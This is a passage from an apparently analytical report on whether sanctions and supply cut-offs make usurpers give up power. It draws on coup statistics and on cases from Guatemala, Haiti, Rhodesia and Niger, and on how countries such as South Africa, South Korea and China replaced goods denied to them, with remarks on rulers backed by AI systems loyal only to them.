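Most of this research covers what happens after sanctions begin. *Economic interdependence and post-coup democratization* (Powell and Chacha, 2016) addresses dependence more directly by examining whether soldiers who seize power give it up sooner in countries with more foreign trade.

They argue that even without a threat of a cut-off from abroad, a coup frightens investors and trading partners, who cannot tell whether the new rulers will honour contracts. The loss of confidence does more damage in a complex economy, which soldiers tend to be poor at running. The plotters may therefore hand power to an elected government to restore confidence, which also protects the army's own income.

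Powell and Chacha describe their study as an assessment of over 200 coups between 1950 and 2010, but their main trade model covers only 147 successful coups in 65 countries. Twenty-seven of those coups were followed by democracy in the third year. In this model, doubling a country's trade raises the odds of democracy by about 38%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 77%. The predicted probability of democracy is 9% for a country at the 20th percentile for trade and 45% for one at the 80th.

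That is a large difference, but it may not reflect dependence. The study measures the total value of imports and exports, which is high in any large economy, even one that could manage without most of its trade. The reported probabilities imply that the country at the 80th percentile trades almost a hundred times as much as the one at the 20th. The model controls for income per person but not for population. The study also doesn't measure how easily a country could find other suppliers, which is Hirschman's test.

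With only 27 democratic outcomes and six explanatory variables, a few unusual countries could also change the result. The link remained when Powell and Chacha applied two statistical corrections for rare events and when they tried periods of two to five years instead of three. Democracy was also more likely where people kept more of their money in banks, a sign that they trusted contracts, and where more of them held life insurance. The life-insurance model predicts that the probability of democracy rises from about 7% at the 20th percentile of life-insurance holding to over 90% at the 80th, which is hard to believe from 104 coups.

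This evidence is also subject to selection. In an earlier study, Powell and Chacha found that coups are less common in countries with more trade and foreign investment. Those who seize power in such countries despite the likely consequences may differ from the plotters whom trade deterred, either because they are unusually desperate or because they planned from the start to hold an election.

Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans, in *Coups and Democracy* (2014), found that most successful coups before 1991 put durable rulers in power, while most later ones led to competitive elections. According to Powell and Chacha's summary of the study, after the Cold War states that depended on aid were significantly more likely to hold elections within five years of a coup. Marinov and Goemans attribute this to Western donors, who made aid conditional on elections.

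A donor's power to withhold aid is the closest statistical parallel to a supplier's threat, because the donor controls something that the new rulers need and cannot easily get elsewhere. The change after 1991 suggests that dependence had little effect until donors were willing to use it. During the Cold War, Western governments often cared more about a ruler's alliances than about how he took power, and a ruler who lost Western aid might get Soviet aid instead. In terms of the deterrence formula, supplier resolve rose and replacement became harder at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the data which mattered more.

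Trade can also reduce what a plotter stands to gain. Xuepeng Liu and Emanuel Ornelas argue in *Free Trade Agreements and the Consolidation of Democracy* (2014) that authoritarian groups seek power partly for the profits of protected industries, and that free trade agreements reduce those profits by removing much of the protection. In data on more than a hundred countries between 1960 and 2007, they found that democracies with more such agreements lasted longer.

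They also found that unstable democracies were more eager to sign agreements, apparently for this reason. Causation therefore runs in both directions, and the two effects are hard to separate. Whether an agreement deters a plotter also depends on what the plotter wants. A free trade agreement might discourage a general who hopes to profit from an import monopoly, but it would do little to stop someone who wants control of the police and the country's AI systems.

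### Removing a ruler or restoring lawful government

These studies count different outcomes, and a new dictator would satisfy several of them.

| Study | Outcome it counts | Does replacing one dictator with another count? |
|---|---|---|
| Marinov | The leader loses office | Yes |
| Escribà-Folch and Wright | An authoritarian ruler loses office | Yes |
| Langer | A coup occurs or succeeds | Yes |
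| Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti | The target meets the sender's demand | Only if it meets the demand |
| Marinov and Goemans | The country holds an election within five years of a coup | No, unless he holds an election |
| Powell and Chacha | The country is a democracy in the third year after a coup | No |

The last two can give different answers about the same country. Soldiers in Mauritania seized power in 2005, allowed an election in 2007 and removed the winner in 2008. Powell and Chacha do not count this as a transition to democracy, though they accept that it might meet Marinov and Goemans' criteria. Even their measure does not quite capture the restoration of lawful government. Their main sample contains only coups against authoritarian governments, so a transition usually creates a democracy rather than restoring one that the coup destroyed. They include coups against democracies only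 in additional tests.

As a rough calculation, suppose a usurper spends five years under Western sanctions and Langer's estimate for successful coups after 1991 applies to him. An extra 2.1 percentage points a year would raise the chance that a coup removes him by about 10 points over the five years, or by 3 to 17 points using the interval. According to Powell and Chacha, between 16% and 25% of countries are democracies five years after a coup, depending on the definition. Multiplying the two gives only about a 2% chance that sanctions lead to a coup and then to democracy.

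This leaves out elections, negotiated departures and concessions, and it combines figures from different samples, so it is not a forecast. A coup may also make democracy more likely, even if it remains improbable. Powell and Clayton Thyne found that authoritarian regimes with a recent coup were about twice as likely to democratise as those without one. Still, suppliers that want to restore lawful government would need to do more than weaken the ruler. The donors that Marinov and Goemans studied asked for elections, a demand that a new junta cannot meet simply by replacing the old one.

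### From poor countries to a leading AI state

Few of these cases resemble a power grab in the United States or another rich country that leads in AI. Coups mostly happen in very poor and economically isolated states. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti note that the Global North imposes most sanctions, while the targets are concentrated in the Global South. The United States therefore appears in the data mainly as a country imposing sanctions. There are almost no cases of it as a target, so no statistical correction can show how it would respond.

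Some of the mechanisms would probably be weaker in the world's largest economy. Aid conditions could not work against a country that receives no aid. A rich state could keep paying its officials and officers through a long recession, much as oil revenue lets dictators do. A coup in a small country may frighten away investors who have many alternatives, but they would find it much harder to leave an economy that large.

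AI loyal to the ruler would make sanctions even less likely to lead to a coup. In the example based on Langer's rule, an officer whose loyalty was worth only 5 joined the plot because it had a 40% chance of success. If the ruler's guards were machines that obeyed only him, that chance might be 20%. The left side of the inequality would then fall from 10 to −20, and the officer would stay loyal even if sanctions had reduced his rewards to nothing. Shortages could make the ruler's supporters poorer without giving them a way to remove him.

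The finding about personal rulers is harder to apply. Someone who governed through AI loyal to him alone would run a highly personal regime, the type that Escribà-Folch and Wright found most exposed to sanctions. But he would need less money to pay supporters, and he would depend on foreign chips, parts and servicing much as other personal rulers depend on foreign revenue. No dataset records the loss of these supplies, so the statistics cannot show how such a ruler would react to it.

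The statistics suggest that outside pressure works best early, since democracies comply more readily and the effect on coups is largest at the start. A hardware cut-off would have its greatest effect later, because installed accelerators may last for years. By then, an elected leader could have removed the voters, judges and legislators who might have made him give in. In the early months, suppliers would have to rely on his fear of future shortages, or on services they could withdraw at once.

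## Four power grabs that met a foreign cut-off

Case histories can sometimes show how a loss imposed from abroad reaches a ruler and who passes it on, which statistical averages cannot. In Guatemala, Haiti, Rhodesia and Niger, someone took or kept power unlawfully, and foreign governments responded by withholding things each country depended on. Guatemala's president fell within a week. Haiti's generals held out for three years, and Rhodesia's government for almost eleven before it made a major concession. Niger's junta is still in office.

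### Guatemala, 1993

On 25 May 1993 President Jorge Serrano suspended key parts of the constitution, dissolved Congress, dismissed the judges of the two highest courts and began to rule by decree, according to Amnesty International (1993). The army supported him at first.

Foreign governments withheld aid from Guatemala and threatened to restrict its exports, but they did not stop selling to it, so the case only partly resembles a supply cut-off. According to *Déjà Coup and the Forgotten "Autogolpe"* (2009), a post from the Center for Global Development in Washington, the United States stopped economic aid within four days, the European Community followed a day later, and Japan a few days after that. The United States also threatened to end tariff preferences for Guatemalan exporters.

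The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemalans and US Put Pressure On President to Restore Democracy* put Guatemala's exports to the United States in the previous year at about $200 million, presumably counting only duty-free goods. Washington was already reviewing Guatemala's labour practices and expected to announce its next step on 1 June, so it had a procedure for carrying out the threat and was less likely to be bluffing.

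Nobody offered, or had time, to replace the aid or the market. The army removed Serrano on 1 June and tried to install his vice-president, Gustavo Espina, who had backed the self-coup. Businesses, unions and grassroots groups formed an alliance against Espina, according to the magazine Envío, and the US secretary of state repeated the threat of trade sanctions. Two days later the army and Espina gave way. On 5 June Congress elected the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, as president.

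The crisis lasted eleven days. A few days without aid cannot have emptied the treasury, and the exporters never lost their trade preferences, so any foreign influence must have come from fear of later losses. An executive told the Los Angeles Times (1993) how business leaders acted on this fear. They met in secret, sent teams to talk to the US embassy and to the armed forces, whose officers could remove the president, and hesitantly brought in the unions.

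Serrano might have fallen without any foreign threat. Journalists handed out banned newspapers in the capital, and the electoral tribunal refused to organise the vote he wanted for an assembly to rewrite the constitution, according to another article in the Los Angeles Times (1993). The Christian Science Monitor's *Democracy Wins a Round in Guatemala* credits the sanctions threat with strengthening these opponents. Events moved too quickly for their order to show how much the threat and the domestic opposition each contributed.

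*Latin-American Autogolpes* (Cameron, 1998) compares Serrano's failure with the success of Alberto Fujimori, who closed Peru's congress in April 1992. The United States suspended aid to Peru too, and Fujimori's business allies and economic advisers, worried about access to foreign finance, persuaded him to call early elections. But he was popular and had the army's support, so he stayed in office and won re-election in 1995. Foreign pressure helped bring down Serrano but not Fujimori, probably because so many Guatemalans already wanted Serrano gone.

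### Haiti, 1991–94

Haitian soldiers led by Lieutenant General Raoul Cédras overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the country's first democratically elected president, at the end of September 1991. Haiti imported all its oil, and the United States was its main trading partner. The Organization of American States (OAS) called for a trade embargo in October, and the United States began enforcing one in November.

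The United Nations added an oil and arms embargo in June 1993. It suspended the embargo in August, after Cédras agreed to let Aristide return, and reinstated it on 13 October because Cédras had broken the agreement. The Security Council also froze the military leaders' foreign assets and then authorised a naval blockade, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Haiti*.

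The early embargo on Haiti was weak. US customs officers had seized 104 illegal shipments by July 1992, but these were worth only $1.1 million in total, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The most important seizure was 282,500 pounds of motor oil, which a businessman in Haiti said importers had easily replaced from the neighboring Dominican Republic. The US Treasury office in charge did not run an airtight embargo because nobody had told it to, according to The Seattle Times' *Poorly Enforced Sanctions Botch U.S. Embargo Of Haiti* (1994).

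The Dominican Republic remained Haiti's alternative supplier after the UN embargo resumed. Time magazine reported that petrol cost $2 a gallon on the Dominican side of the border and $7 on the Haitian side. At those prices, a smuggler could sell a 55-gallon drum for $275 more than it cost. The Dominican government stationed more than 10,000 troops along the border, but boats full of petrol drums still crossed.

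Haiti's soldiers took part in this trade. Nearly six months into the renewed embargo, they were "awash in gasoline and profits", according to Time. Some of Cédras's supporters earned more under the embargo than they would have without it, so their yearly loss *L* in the deterrence formula was negative.

Other Haitians suffered heavily. Gibbons and Garfield (1999), in *The impact of economic sanctions on health and human rights in Haiti*, found falling incomes, rising unemployment and poorer nutrition. But according to The Moscow Times, at least 70% of the workforce was in the informal sector, which included subsistence farming and the army's own smuggling. An economy like this can become much poorer without stopping, and most of those who became poorer had no influence over the generals.

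In July 1994 the Security Council authorised the use of force. On 18 September, while American paratroopers were already flying to Haiti, Cédras agreed to leave. The first of 23,000 troops landed the next day (Girard 2004, *Peacekeeping, Politics, and the 1994 US Intervention in Haiti*), and Aristide returned in October.

The invasion explains the timing far better than the embargo, which had been in force in some form for most of the previous three years. The embargo may still have contributed indirectly, because poverty and repression drove thousands of Haitians to sea in small boats, and their arrival gave the US government a domestic reason to end the crisis. This could happen only because Haiti is close to Florida. A cut-off that impoverished a distant country would put much less pressure on the governments that imposed it.

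### Rhodesia, 1965–79

On 11 November 1965, Ian Smith's government declared the British colony of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, independent. It did so to keep power in the hands of white settlers, about 5% of the population. Britain responded in December with an oil embargo.

Time reported that Rhodesia used 280,000 tons of oil a year and got nearly all of it by pipeline from the port of Beira in Mozambique, then a Portuguese colony. Its normal reserve of about 32,000 tons would last six weeks, but Smith seemed to have quietly built up enough for six months before he acted. Oil supplied only 27% of the country's energy, since trains, power stations and most factories ran on coal. Smith could also keep the army and farms supplied by rationing private motorists.

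The embargo caused shortages in Zambia first, because Smith cut off the fuel that reached it through Rhodesia. Petrol stations closed, drivers got less than a gallon a week, and Britain had to fly in oil, according to another report in Time. A ruler who controls his neighbours' supply routes can make an embargo harm the countries that support it.

From 1966 to 1975 the Royal Navy patrolled the sea off Beira, Mozambique, to stop tankers bringing oil for Rhodesia. Mobley, in *The Beira Patrol*, judges that the navy patrolled skilfully but the embargo failed because Britain did not and could not extend the patrol to other ports. Oil still reached Rhodesia by road and rail through South Africa and other parts of Mozambique. A British inquiry reported in 1978 that subsidiaries of BP and Shell had helped supply it.

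In 1968 the Security Council ordered all UN members to stop almost all trade with Rhodesia. Mlambo's *Honoured More in the Breach than in the Observance* finds that most countries, including some that had led the campaign for sanctions, broke them or did little to enforce them. South Africa never accepted the sanctions, partly because their success would have set a precedent for sanctions against South Africa itself. Meanwhile, Rhodesian factories began making many of the consumer goods that the country had imported.

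After Portuguese rule in Mozambique ended in 1975, the new government there sheltered guerrillas fighting Smith and, in March 1976, closed the border with Rhodesia. Most Rhodesian trade then had to pass through South Africa. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, asked the South African prime minister, John Vorster, to help end white rule in Rhodesia. According to *History lesson* (Miller, 2016), Vorster hoped that cooperation would win his own government enough goodwill to survive the Soweto uprising. South Africa slowed deliveries of fuel and ammunition and withdrew helicopter crews who had been fighting for Rhodesia. On 24 September 1976 Smith publicly accepted majority rule within two years.

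Majority rule took longer than Smith had promised. Talks in Geneva failed, he arranged a settlement that left whites with much of their power, and the war went on. The parties signed a final agreement in London in December 1979, and Zimbabwe became independent in April 1980.

The war is the main rival explanation. It was killing more people each year and taking white men away from their jobs, and many white families were leaving. But it also made South Africa's pressure more effective, because the army was using up fuel and ammunition that it could have stored in peacetime. Smith had refused majority rule through more than ten years of sanctions, but he accepted it within months of losing Vorster's full support. He probably did so because the guerrilla war had made these supplies essential and South Africa controlled them.

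Kissinger also gained more by pressing Rhodesia's supplier than Britain had by pressing Rhodesia. Clayton and colleagues ask whether to coerce a government or the firms around it, and the choice between pressing a ruler and pressing its supplier is similar. An alternative supplier may have less at stake than the ruler it supports, and so may be easier to persuade.

### Niger, from 2023

General Abdourahamane Tiani overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on 26 July 2023. On 30 July the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) closed its members' borders with Niger and stopped trade and financial dealings. It gave the junta a week to reinstate Bazoum and threatened to use force.

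Nigeria disconnected the high-voltage line to Niger on 1 August. Niger got 70% of its electricity from Nigeria, according to the national power company, cited in Garowe Online's *Nigeria cuts electricity to Niger after coup*. The cut therefore left Niger with 30% of its usual supply unless local power stations raised their output. *Niger Was One Coup Too Many in the Sahel*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, reported that West Africa's regional central bank also cut off financial operations.

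The junta had other trade routes. Of the seven neighbours that Trendtype's *The implications of the coup in Niger* lists, only Nigeria and Benin closed their borders, although they had been Niger's most important routes to the sea. Algeria, Libya and Chad did not belong to ECOWAS, and the military governments in Mali and Burkina Faso sided with Tiani. The junta turned to Russia for security and ended military cooperation with France and the United States.

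Niger did not immediately find a comparable replacement for Nigerian electricity, but the shortage did not turn people against the junta. A trader stuck at the border told HumAngle that many still supported the coup despite the power cuts (*Turmoil, Blackouts And Blockades*). Only about a fifth of Nigeriens had electricity at home. BusinessDay found that Nigerians suffered too, because border towns lost their trade. Writing in December, Obasi (2023), an adviser at the International Crisis Group, said that civilians were bearing much of the burden and urged ECOWAS to aim its sanctions at the junta's leaders.

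According to the Council on Foreign Relations, ECOWAS defence chiefs met to plan an intervention while Nigeria's president sent envoys to Niger, whom the junta turned away. The deadline passed, and ECOWAS did not carry out its threat to invade.

ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on 24 February 2024, after almost seven months, citing humanitarian reasons. Niger's ruler had not given in, and Bazoum was still a prisoner. A month earlier, Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso had announced that they were leaving the bloc, which gave ECOWAS a reason to be conciliatory.

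Tiani was still in power in November 2026, but his position was not secure. After the August mutiny, which Russian forces helped to suppress, he replaced the head of the armed forces. Vanguard's *Niger appoints new chief of staff after thwarted mutiny* (2026) reported that Bazoum had been in detention since the coup. Africa Intelligence's *Tiani holds precarious post-mutiny position* (2026) described deep divisions in the army. The junta named a new police chief on 16 November (Silva Santos, *Niger's Junta Names New Police Chief*, 2026). Ten days later, armed men killed 13 National Guard members in western Niger, according to AP's *Armed Group Kills 13 Soldiers in Western Niger Attack, Defense Ministry Says* (2026), which also reported that analysts say security has worsened since the coup.

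The sanctions had ended two and a half years before the mutiny, so they are unlikely to have caused it. The alternative suppliers do not fully explain why Tiani survived the sanctions, because he also benefited from popular anger at France and ECOWAS's unwillingness to invade.

### Speed, alternative suppliers and opposition

| Case | What foreigners withheld or threatened | Who made up the shortfall | Opposition inside the country | Time from seizure to outcome |
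|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | Aid and tariff preferences | Nobody | Business, unions, press and public bodies, with access to the army | President fell in 7 days |
| Haiti | Oil and most other trade | Dominican smugglers | Widespread, but unarmed and under attack | Junta agreed to leave after 3 years, facing invasion |
| Rhodesia | Oil and most other trade; later military supplies | South Africa and Portugal, until 1975–76 | Guerrilla armies | Major concession after almost 11 years |
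| Niger | Electricity, border trade and finance | Neighbours outside the embargo; Russia for security | Weak at first; a mutiny in 2026 | Junta still in office after 3 years |

Suppliers that acted quickly did not always succeed. Nigeria disconnected its power line to Niger six days after the coup there, nearly as fast as Washington stopped aid to Guatemala. The size of the loss does not explain the outcomes either, since Guatemalans lost very little before Serrano fell, while Nigeriens lost most of their electricity.

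Only Guatemala had both a well-connected opposition and no alternative supplier, so comparing it with Haiti and Niger cannot show which mattered more. Rhodesia is a better test because the same ruler faced sanctions first with South Africa's full support and later without it. He conceded after losing that full support, which suggests that the alternative supplier mattered, although the war was also getting worse.

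An alternative supplier does not have to replace everything that was cut off. Smuggled petrol kept Haiti's army driving while ordinary buses disappeared from the streets, and Niger's junta needed soldiers and open roads more than it needed electricity in people's homes. A ruler who decides who gets the remaining supplies may have all he needs even when the country is 70% short.

### Leverage and linkage

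In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), Levitsky and Way compared 35 regimes from 1990 to 2008, all of which held elections that the opposition could contest, but on very unfair terms. They distinguish Western leverage (a government's vulnerability to Western pressure for democracy) from linkage (the density of the country's economic, political, social and other ties to the United States and the European Union).

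Two countries can be equally vulnerable to an American embargo but have very different ties to the United States. Suppose each sends half its exports there. In one, a state company sells a single mineral through one office. In the other, thousands of firms sell clothes and vegetables, their owners have family in Miami, and local newspapers work with American ones. An embargo might cost both countries the same, but in the second, far more people would expect it and have a reason to complain to their president.

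Levitsky and Way conclude that linkage mattered more. Where it was high, no authoritarian government in their sample was still in power in 2008, and nearly every change of government led to democracy. They describe Eastern Europe and the Americas as the regions with extensive linkage, so sorting their cases by region gives a rough check on this conclusion.

| Region | Regimes | Became democratic | Changed rulers without becoming democratic | Stayed authoritarian and stable |
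|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas and Eastern Europe | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Africa, Asia and the former Soviet Union | 23 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Leverage alone had a narrower effect. In countries with few Western ties, it often decided whether a poorly organised government survived, but the next government was frequently authoritarian too. Even weak governments lasted if another power helped them, as in Cameroon, Gabon and, after 1994, Belarus. Sanctions scholars call this other power a "black knight". Levitsky and Way write in *International Linkage and Democratization* that diplomatic pressure and conditions on aid were rarely enough by themselves.

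In the deterrence formula, linkage would raise supplier resolve (*q*), because journalists, emigrants and business partners would make foreign governments notice abuses. It would also raise *L*, because more of the people a ruler needs would have something to lose abroad. Leverage without linkage may cause a large national loss but hardly affect *L*.

The comparison does not fully separate the two. The European Union required its members to be democracies, so several Eastern European governments with close ties to the West also risked losing an exceptionally valuable reward, EU membership. The regions also differ in wealth and distance from Western capitals. The study covers a period when the West had few serious rivals as a source of aid and trade, and a ruler today could turn to China more easily.

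Of the four cases, only Haiti is in the sample, and it fits the theory badly. Its region is highly linked, yet Levitsky and Way list it among the countries that changed rulers without becoming democratic. A small rebel force drove Aristide from office again in 2004. Guatemala fits better, since its exporters and officers valued their foreign contacts and acted to protect them. Rhodesia's closest ties by 1976 were to South Africa, so South African pressure influenced Smith after London's had failed. Niger had fewer Western-linked businesses, and its new rulers gained support by breaking with France.

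### What four chosen cases can establish

A single case can show that something is possible and how it happened. Guatemala shows that foreign pressure can work before a shortage begins, and Niger shows that a government can survive losing most of its country's electricity.

These four cases can't show how often cut-offs succeed. Even if they had been picked at random from all power grabs that met a cut-off, and only Guatemala counted as a success, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 81%. They were not picked at random. They are well documented because they were dramatic or lasted a long time, and they differ from one another in useful ways. Like the sanctions datasets, they also leave out plotters whom the threat of a cut-off deterred.

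### When the people in the middle are gone

In Guatemala, the threat of a loss could affect Serrano only if exporters feared for their sales and officers were willing to remove him. If he had commanded machines loyal only to him, the exporters could have held the same secret meetings, but any officers they won over would have had no troops to lead. The Guatemalan route was the quickest of those in the four cases, and loyal AI would weaken it the most.

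Linkage would weaken for much the same reason, though not completely. Businesspeople and officials with foreign ties could no longer threaten to desert a ruler who did not need them. If they could get information out, they could still tell foreigners what he was doing, which might make suppliers more willing to act.

In September 1994, Haiti's generals faced a foreign army that could defeat theirs, and they responded to that danger. The pressure on them did not depend on any Haitian changing sides. But few countries could threaten a leading AI power this way, and none could do so safely if that power had nuclear weapons.

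South Africa's pressure on Smith would carry over better, because it reduced his means of staying in power and did not rely on dissatisfied white voters. A ruler who needs foreign chips, magnets and servicing has similar weaknesses. But Smith's supplies mattered so much because armed opponents were forcing him to use them up. If a ruler's machines had already defeated everyone who could fight, he would need far fewer replacements, and his installed accelerators might last for years.

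A power cut like Niger's could hurt an AI-dependent ruler more than it hurt Tiani, because soldiers can hold a capital with little electricity, while data centres need a constant supply. But the ruler would also decide who got what electricity was left. If data centres normally used a tenth of the country's electricity and he lost 70% of the supply, the remaining 30% could still run them all at full power. Two-thirds of that 30% would be left for the army, his supporters and his other priorities.

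## How fast targets replace what they are denied

The four cases show little about how long a country takes to make a missing product at home, because smugglers and friendly governments filled many of the gaps. Governments that faced embargoes in wars and trade disputes often had to replace more of the missing products themselves. Most of those conflicts had nothing to do with who governed the country, so these cases can show how fast a country escapes a dependence, but not whether a usurper would give in.

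Countries rarely replace a denied supply on a single date, although the deterrence formula assumes they do. A country may find another seller within weeks, make a poor substitute after a few years and never match the original. It is more practical to measure the time to partial replacement, when new supply ends the worst of the shortage, and to record what that cost and what the country still had to import.

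### Fear of blockade in the 1930s

The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that sanctions, which were meant to prevent war, helped push the world towards it. The Allied blockade of the First World War had contributed to several hundred thousand civilian deaths in Germany. After the war, the League of Nations could call on its members to end all trade with an aggressor. This threat worked against small states, and Mulder credits it with restraining Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925.

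When Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, about fifty members of the League of Nations stopped buying Italian exports and selling Italy arms, but they kept selling it oil. Italy completed its conquest the following May, and the League lifted the sanctions in July. The historian Nicholas Mulder argues that Germany and Japan now feared a stricter embargo against themselves. In autumn 1936, Hitler began a Four-Year Plan to prepare the economy for war, partly by making fuel and rubber from coal. Japan adopted its own synthetic-fuel plan in 1937.

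Germany used about 44 million barrels of oil in 1938 and made about 9 million of them synthetically, according to Peter Becker's *The Role of Synthetic Fuel in World War II Germany* (1981). By early 1944 its synthetic fuel plants were producing about 124,000 barrels a day, five times the 1938 rate. This fuel cost several times as much as imported petrol, and Germany still needed Romanian oil. Japan never reached a tenth of its own target for synthetic fuel.

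Japan tried to replace its lost oil supply by conquest. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, stopped selling it. The navy had enough for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies while they still had fuel, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December to keep the American fleet from interfering. A ruler with a strong army can therefore use his stock time to capture a replacement, which the deterrence formula does not account for.

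Critics of Mulder's argument can reply that all three governments wanted autarky and conquest anyway. Hitler had demanded land in eastern Europe in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s. The German company IG Farben began making synthetic petrol in 1927, and the Nazi government guaranteed it a price in 1933, two years before the sanctions on Italy. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931. Mulder thinks sanctions made the governments pursue these ambitions faster, but does not claim that sanctions created them.

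Given these dates, sanctions are unlikely to have caused the decision to conquer. The case that they pushed Germany toward autarky is stronger, since a government would be unlikely to pay several times the import price for domestic petrol unless it expected to lose its imports. But Hitler expected a blockade largely because he was planning a war. Other rulers who stockpile and build factories may also be preparing for a cut-off they already intend to provoke.

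### South Africa's fuel and weapons

South Africa's white-minority government faced an oil embargo by Arab states from 1973 and a mandatory United Nations arms embargo from 1977. Iran kept selling oil to the country and by 1978 supplied about 90% of its crude, but stopped after the 1979 revolution.

South Africa had coal but no oil, so the state company Sasol had been making petrol from coal since 1955. In December 1974 the government ordered a much larger plant. Even with Sasol's two decades of experience, the plant took more than five years to produce its first oil, in 1980. After Iran's revolution, the government ordered a near copy, which took about three years and opened in 1982.

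The two plants cost roughly 6 billion rand. The government kept the figures secret, so estimates of how much of the country's liquid fuel they supplied range from a third to a half. It bought the rest through traders willing to break the embargo. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that the embargo had made South Africa pay 22 billion rand more for oil between 1973 and 1984, which is well over three times the cost of the plants.

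South Africa's arms industry replaced simpler weapons more successfully than complicated ones. The state arms company Armscor produced armoured vehicles and a long-range gun, the G5, which it developed with illegal help from a North American company. By the 1980s it was exporting weapons. But it never produced a modern fighter aircraft and had to rebuild old French Mirages with Israeli help. South African pilots had nothing comparable to the Cuban MiG-23s they met over Angola in 1987.

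The embargoes may not have caused all of this investment. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, which would have made a second coal plant attractive anyway. South Africa could also buy foreign machinery and borrow from foreign banks until the mid-1980s, advantages that a ruler under a wider embargo would not have.

### Rare earths after 2010

China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths in 2010, when it cut its annual export quota by about 40%. That September, after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped. China denied ordering an embargo, and scholars who have examined the customs data disagree about whether there was one. Either way, many rare-earth prices had risen about tenfold by mid-2011.

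Manufacturers began using less rare-earth material within months, well before new mines could add supply. Eugene Gholz, in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), describes oil refiners using less lanthanum and magnet-makers using less dysprosium. Japan provided $250 million in loans and investment to the Australian company Lynas in 2011, and Lynas's refinery in Malaysia began production about two years later. The American producer Molycorp also expanded, but prices collapsed and it went bankrupt in 2015. A supplier that resumes sales can therefore bankrupt competitors that started or expanded because of its restrictions.

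Laura Alfaro and three colleagues (2025) measured the innovation in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. They used the text of patents to identify inventions related to rare earths, and an input-output table to find which industries relied most on rare earths. After China's restrictions, patenting of these inventions rose outside China, as did exports from the industries that used a lot of rare earths.

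Industries can grow after losing a cheap input. Alfaro and her colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of replacing rare earths with other materials, which makes methods that get more out of each kilogram very valuable when supplies are scarce. Companies invent such methods, and the gains can eventually outweigh the higher price.

The study compares industries that used more of the metals with industries that used less, which is better than comparing the world before and after 2010. But electric cars and wind turbines were also spreading in those years, and both use rare-earth magnets, so the same industries might have patented and exported more even without the restrictions.

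Using a metal more efficiently also does not necessarily reduce dependence on its seller. If a company halves the dysprosium in each motor but makes twice as many motors, it needs as much as before. Japan reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. China no longer mines nearly all the world's rare earths, but it still refines most of them, and it was able to use them as a threat again in 2025.

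### Japan's chemical controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which chip factories use for cleaning and etching; photoresist for EUV machines; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in screens. Japan cited security concerns, but South Korea saw the controls as retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labour.

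According to the Korea International Trade Association, dependence fell much more for some materials than for others. Its photoresist figures cover all types, although the controls applied only to the most advanced ones.

| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42% | 8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | 33% |
| Photoresist | 93% | 77% |

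South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020. The Korean company Soulbrain already made the acid, and by January 2020 it could supply large quantities at the purity chipmakers needed. Photoresist was harder to replace, because each recipe has to suit a particular manufacturing process. Samsung bought some from a company in Belgium, but the Japanese manufacturer JSR partly owned that company, so the Japanese government might have been able to stop those sales too.

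Japan's export controls did not noticeably reduce South Korean chip production. South Korea's chip exports fell by 26% in 2019, but the decline had begun in December 2018, when memory prices were dropping, and exports rose again in 2020. Japan never stopped supply completely. It approved a first photoresist shipment after about five weeks, so nobody knows how long the factories could have kept running under a full embargo.

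South Korea promised 7.8 trillion won (about $6.5 billion) over seven years for research on materials, parts and equipment. This was nearly a hundred times the country's annual hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan, although the money also covered many other products. Foreign companies also helped. The American company DuPont agreed to make EUV photoresist in South Korea, and a Japanese producer expanded its factory there. A usurper under sanctions could not expect this kind of help, so he would probably take longer than South Korea to replace what he was denied.

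Korean companies also continued to buy much of the raw material for hydrogen fluoride from China. Replacing a Japanese step in the supply chain had made them more dependent on a Chinese one.

### Chip controls on China since 2018

In April 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE, which had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. Within a month ZTE said its main operations had stopped. Washington lifted the ban in July, after the company agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership. ZTE had stocks that would last only a short time, no quick replacement for its American suppliers and a clear way to end the ban, a combination that no later Chinese target has faced.

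Huawei, a large telecoms company that also designs chips, held out against American restrictions. In 2019 the United States limited what the company could buy. In 2020 it applied the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September.

Phones with Huawei's own Kirin processors did not return to the market until August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, from a Chinese state newspaper. Huawei says it has since shipped more than 100 million devices with these chips. The replacement therefore took about three years, and it was not equal to the original. When the Kirin 9030 Pro appeared in late 2025, it performed like a three-year-old Android flagship, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Kwang and Lee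 cite in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

### Stockpiling foreign machines

The United States extended its controls to the whole Chinese chip industry in October 2022, but they covered only some machines and some buyers. In 2024 Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, 66% more than in 2022, according to CNAS.

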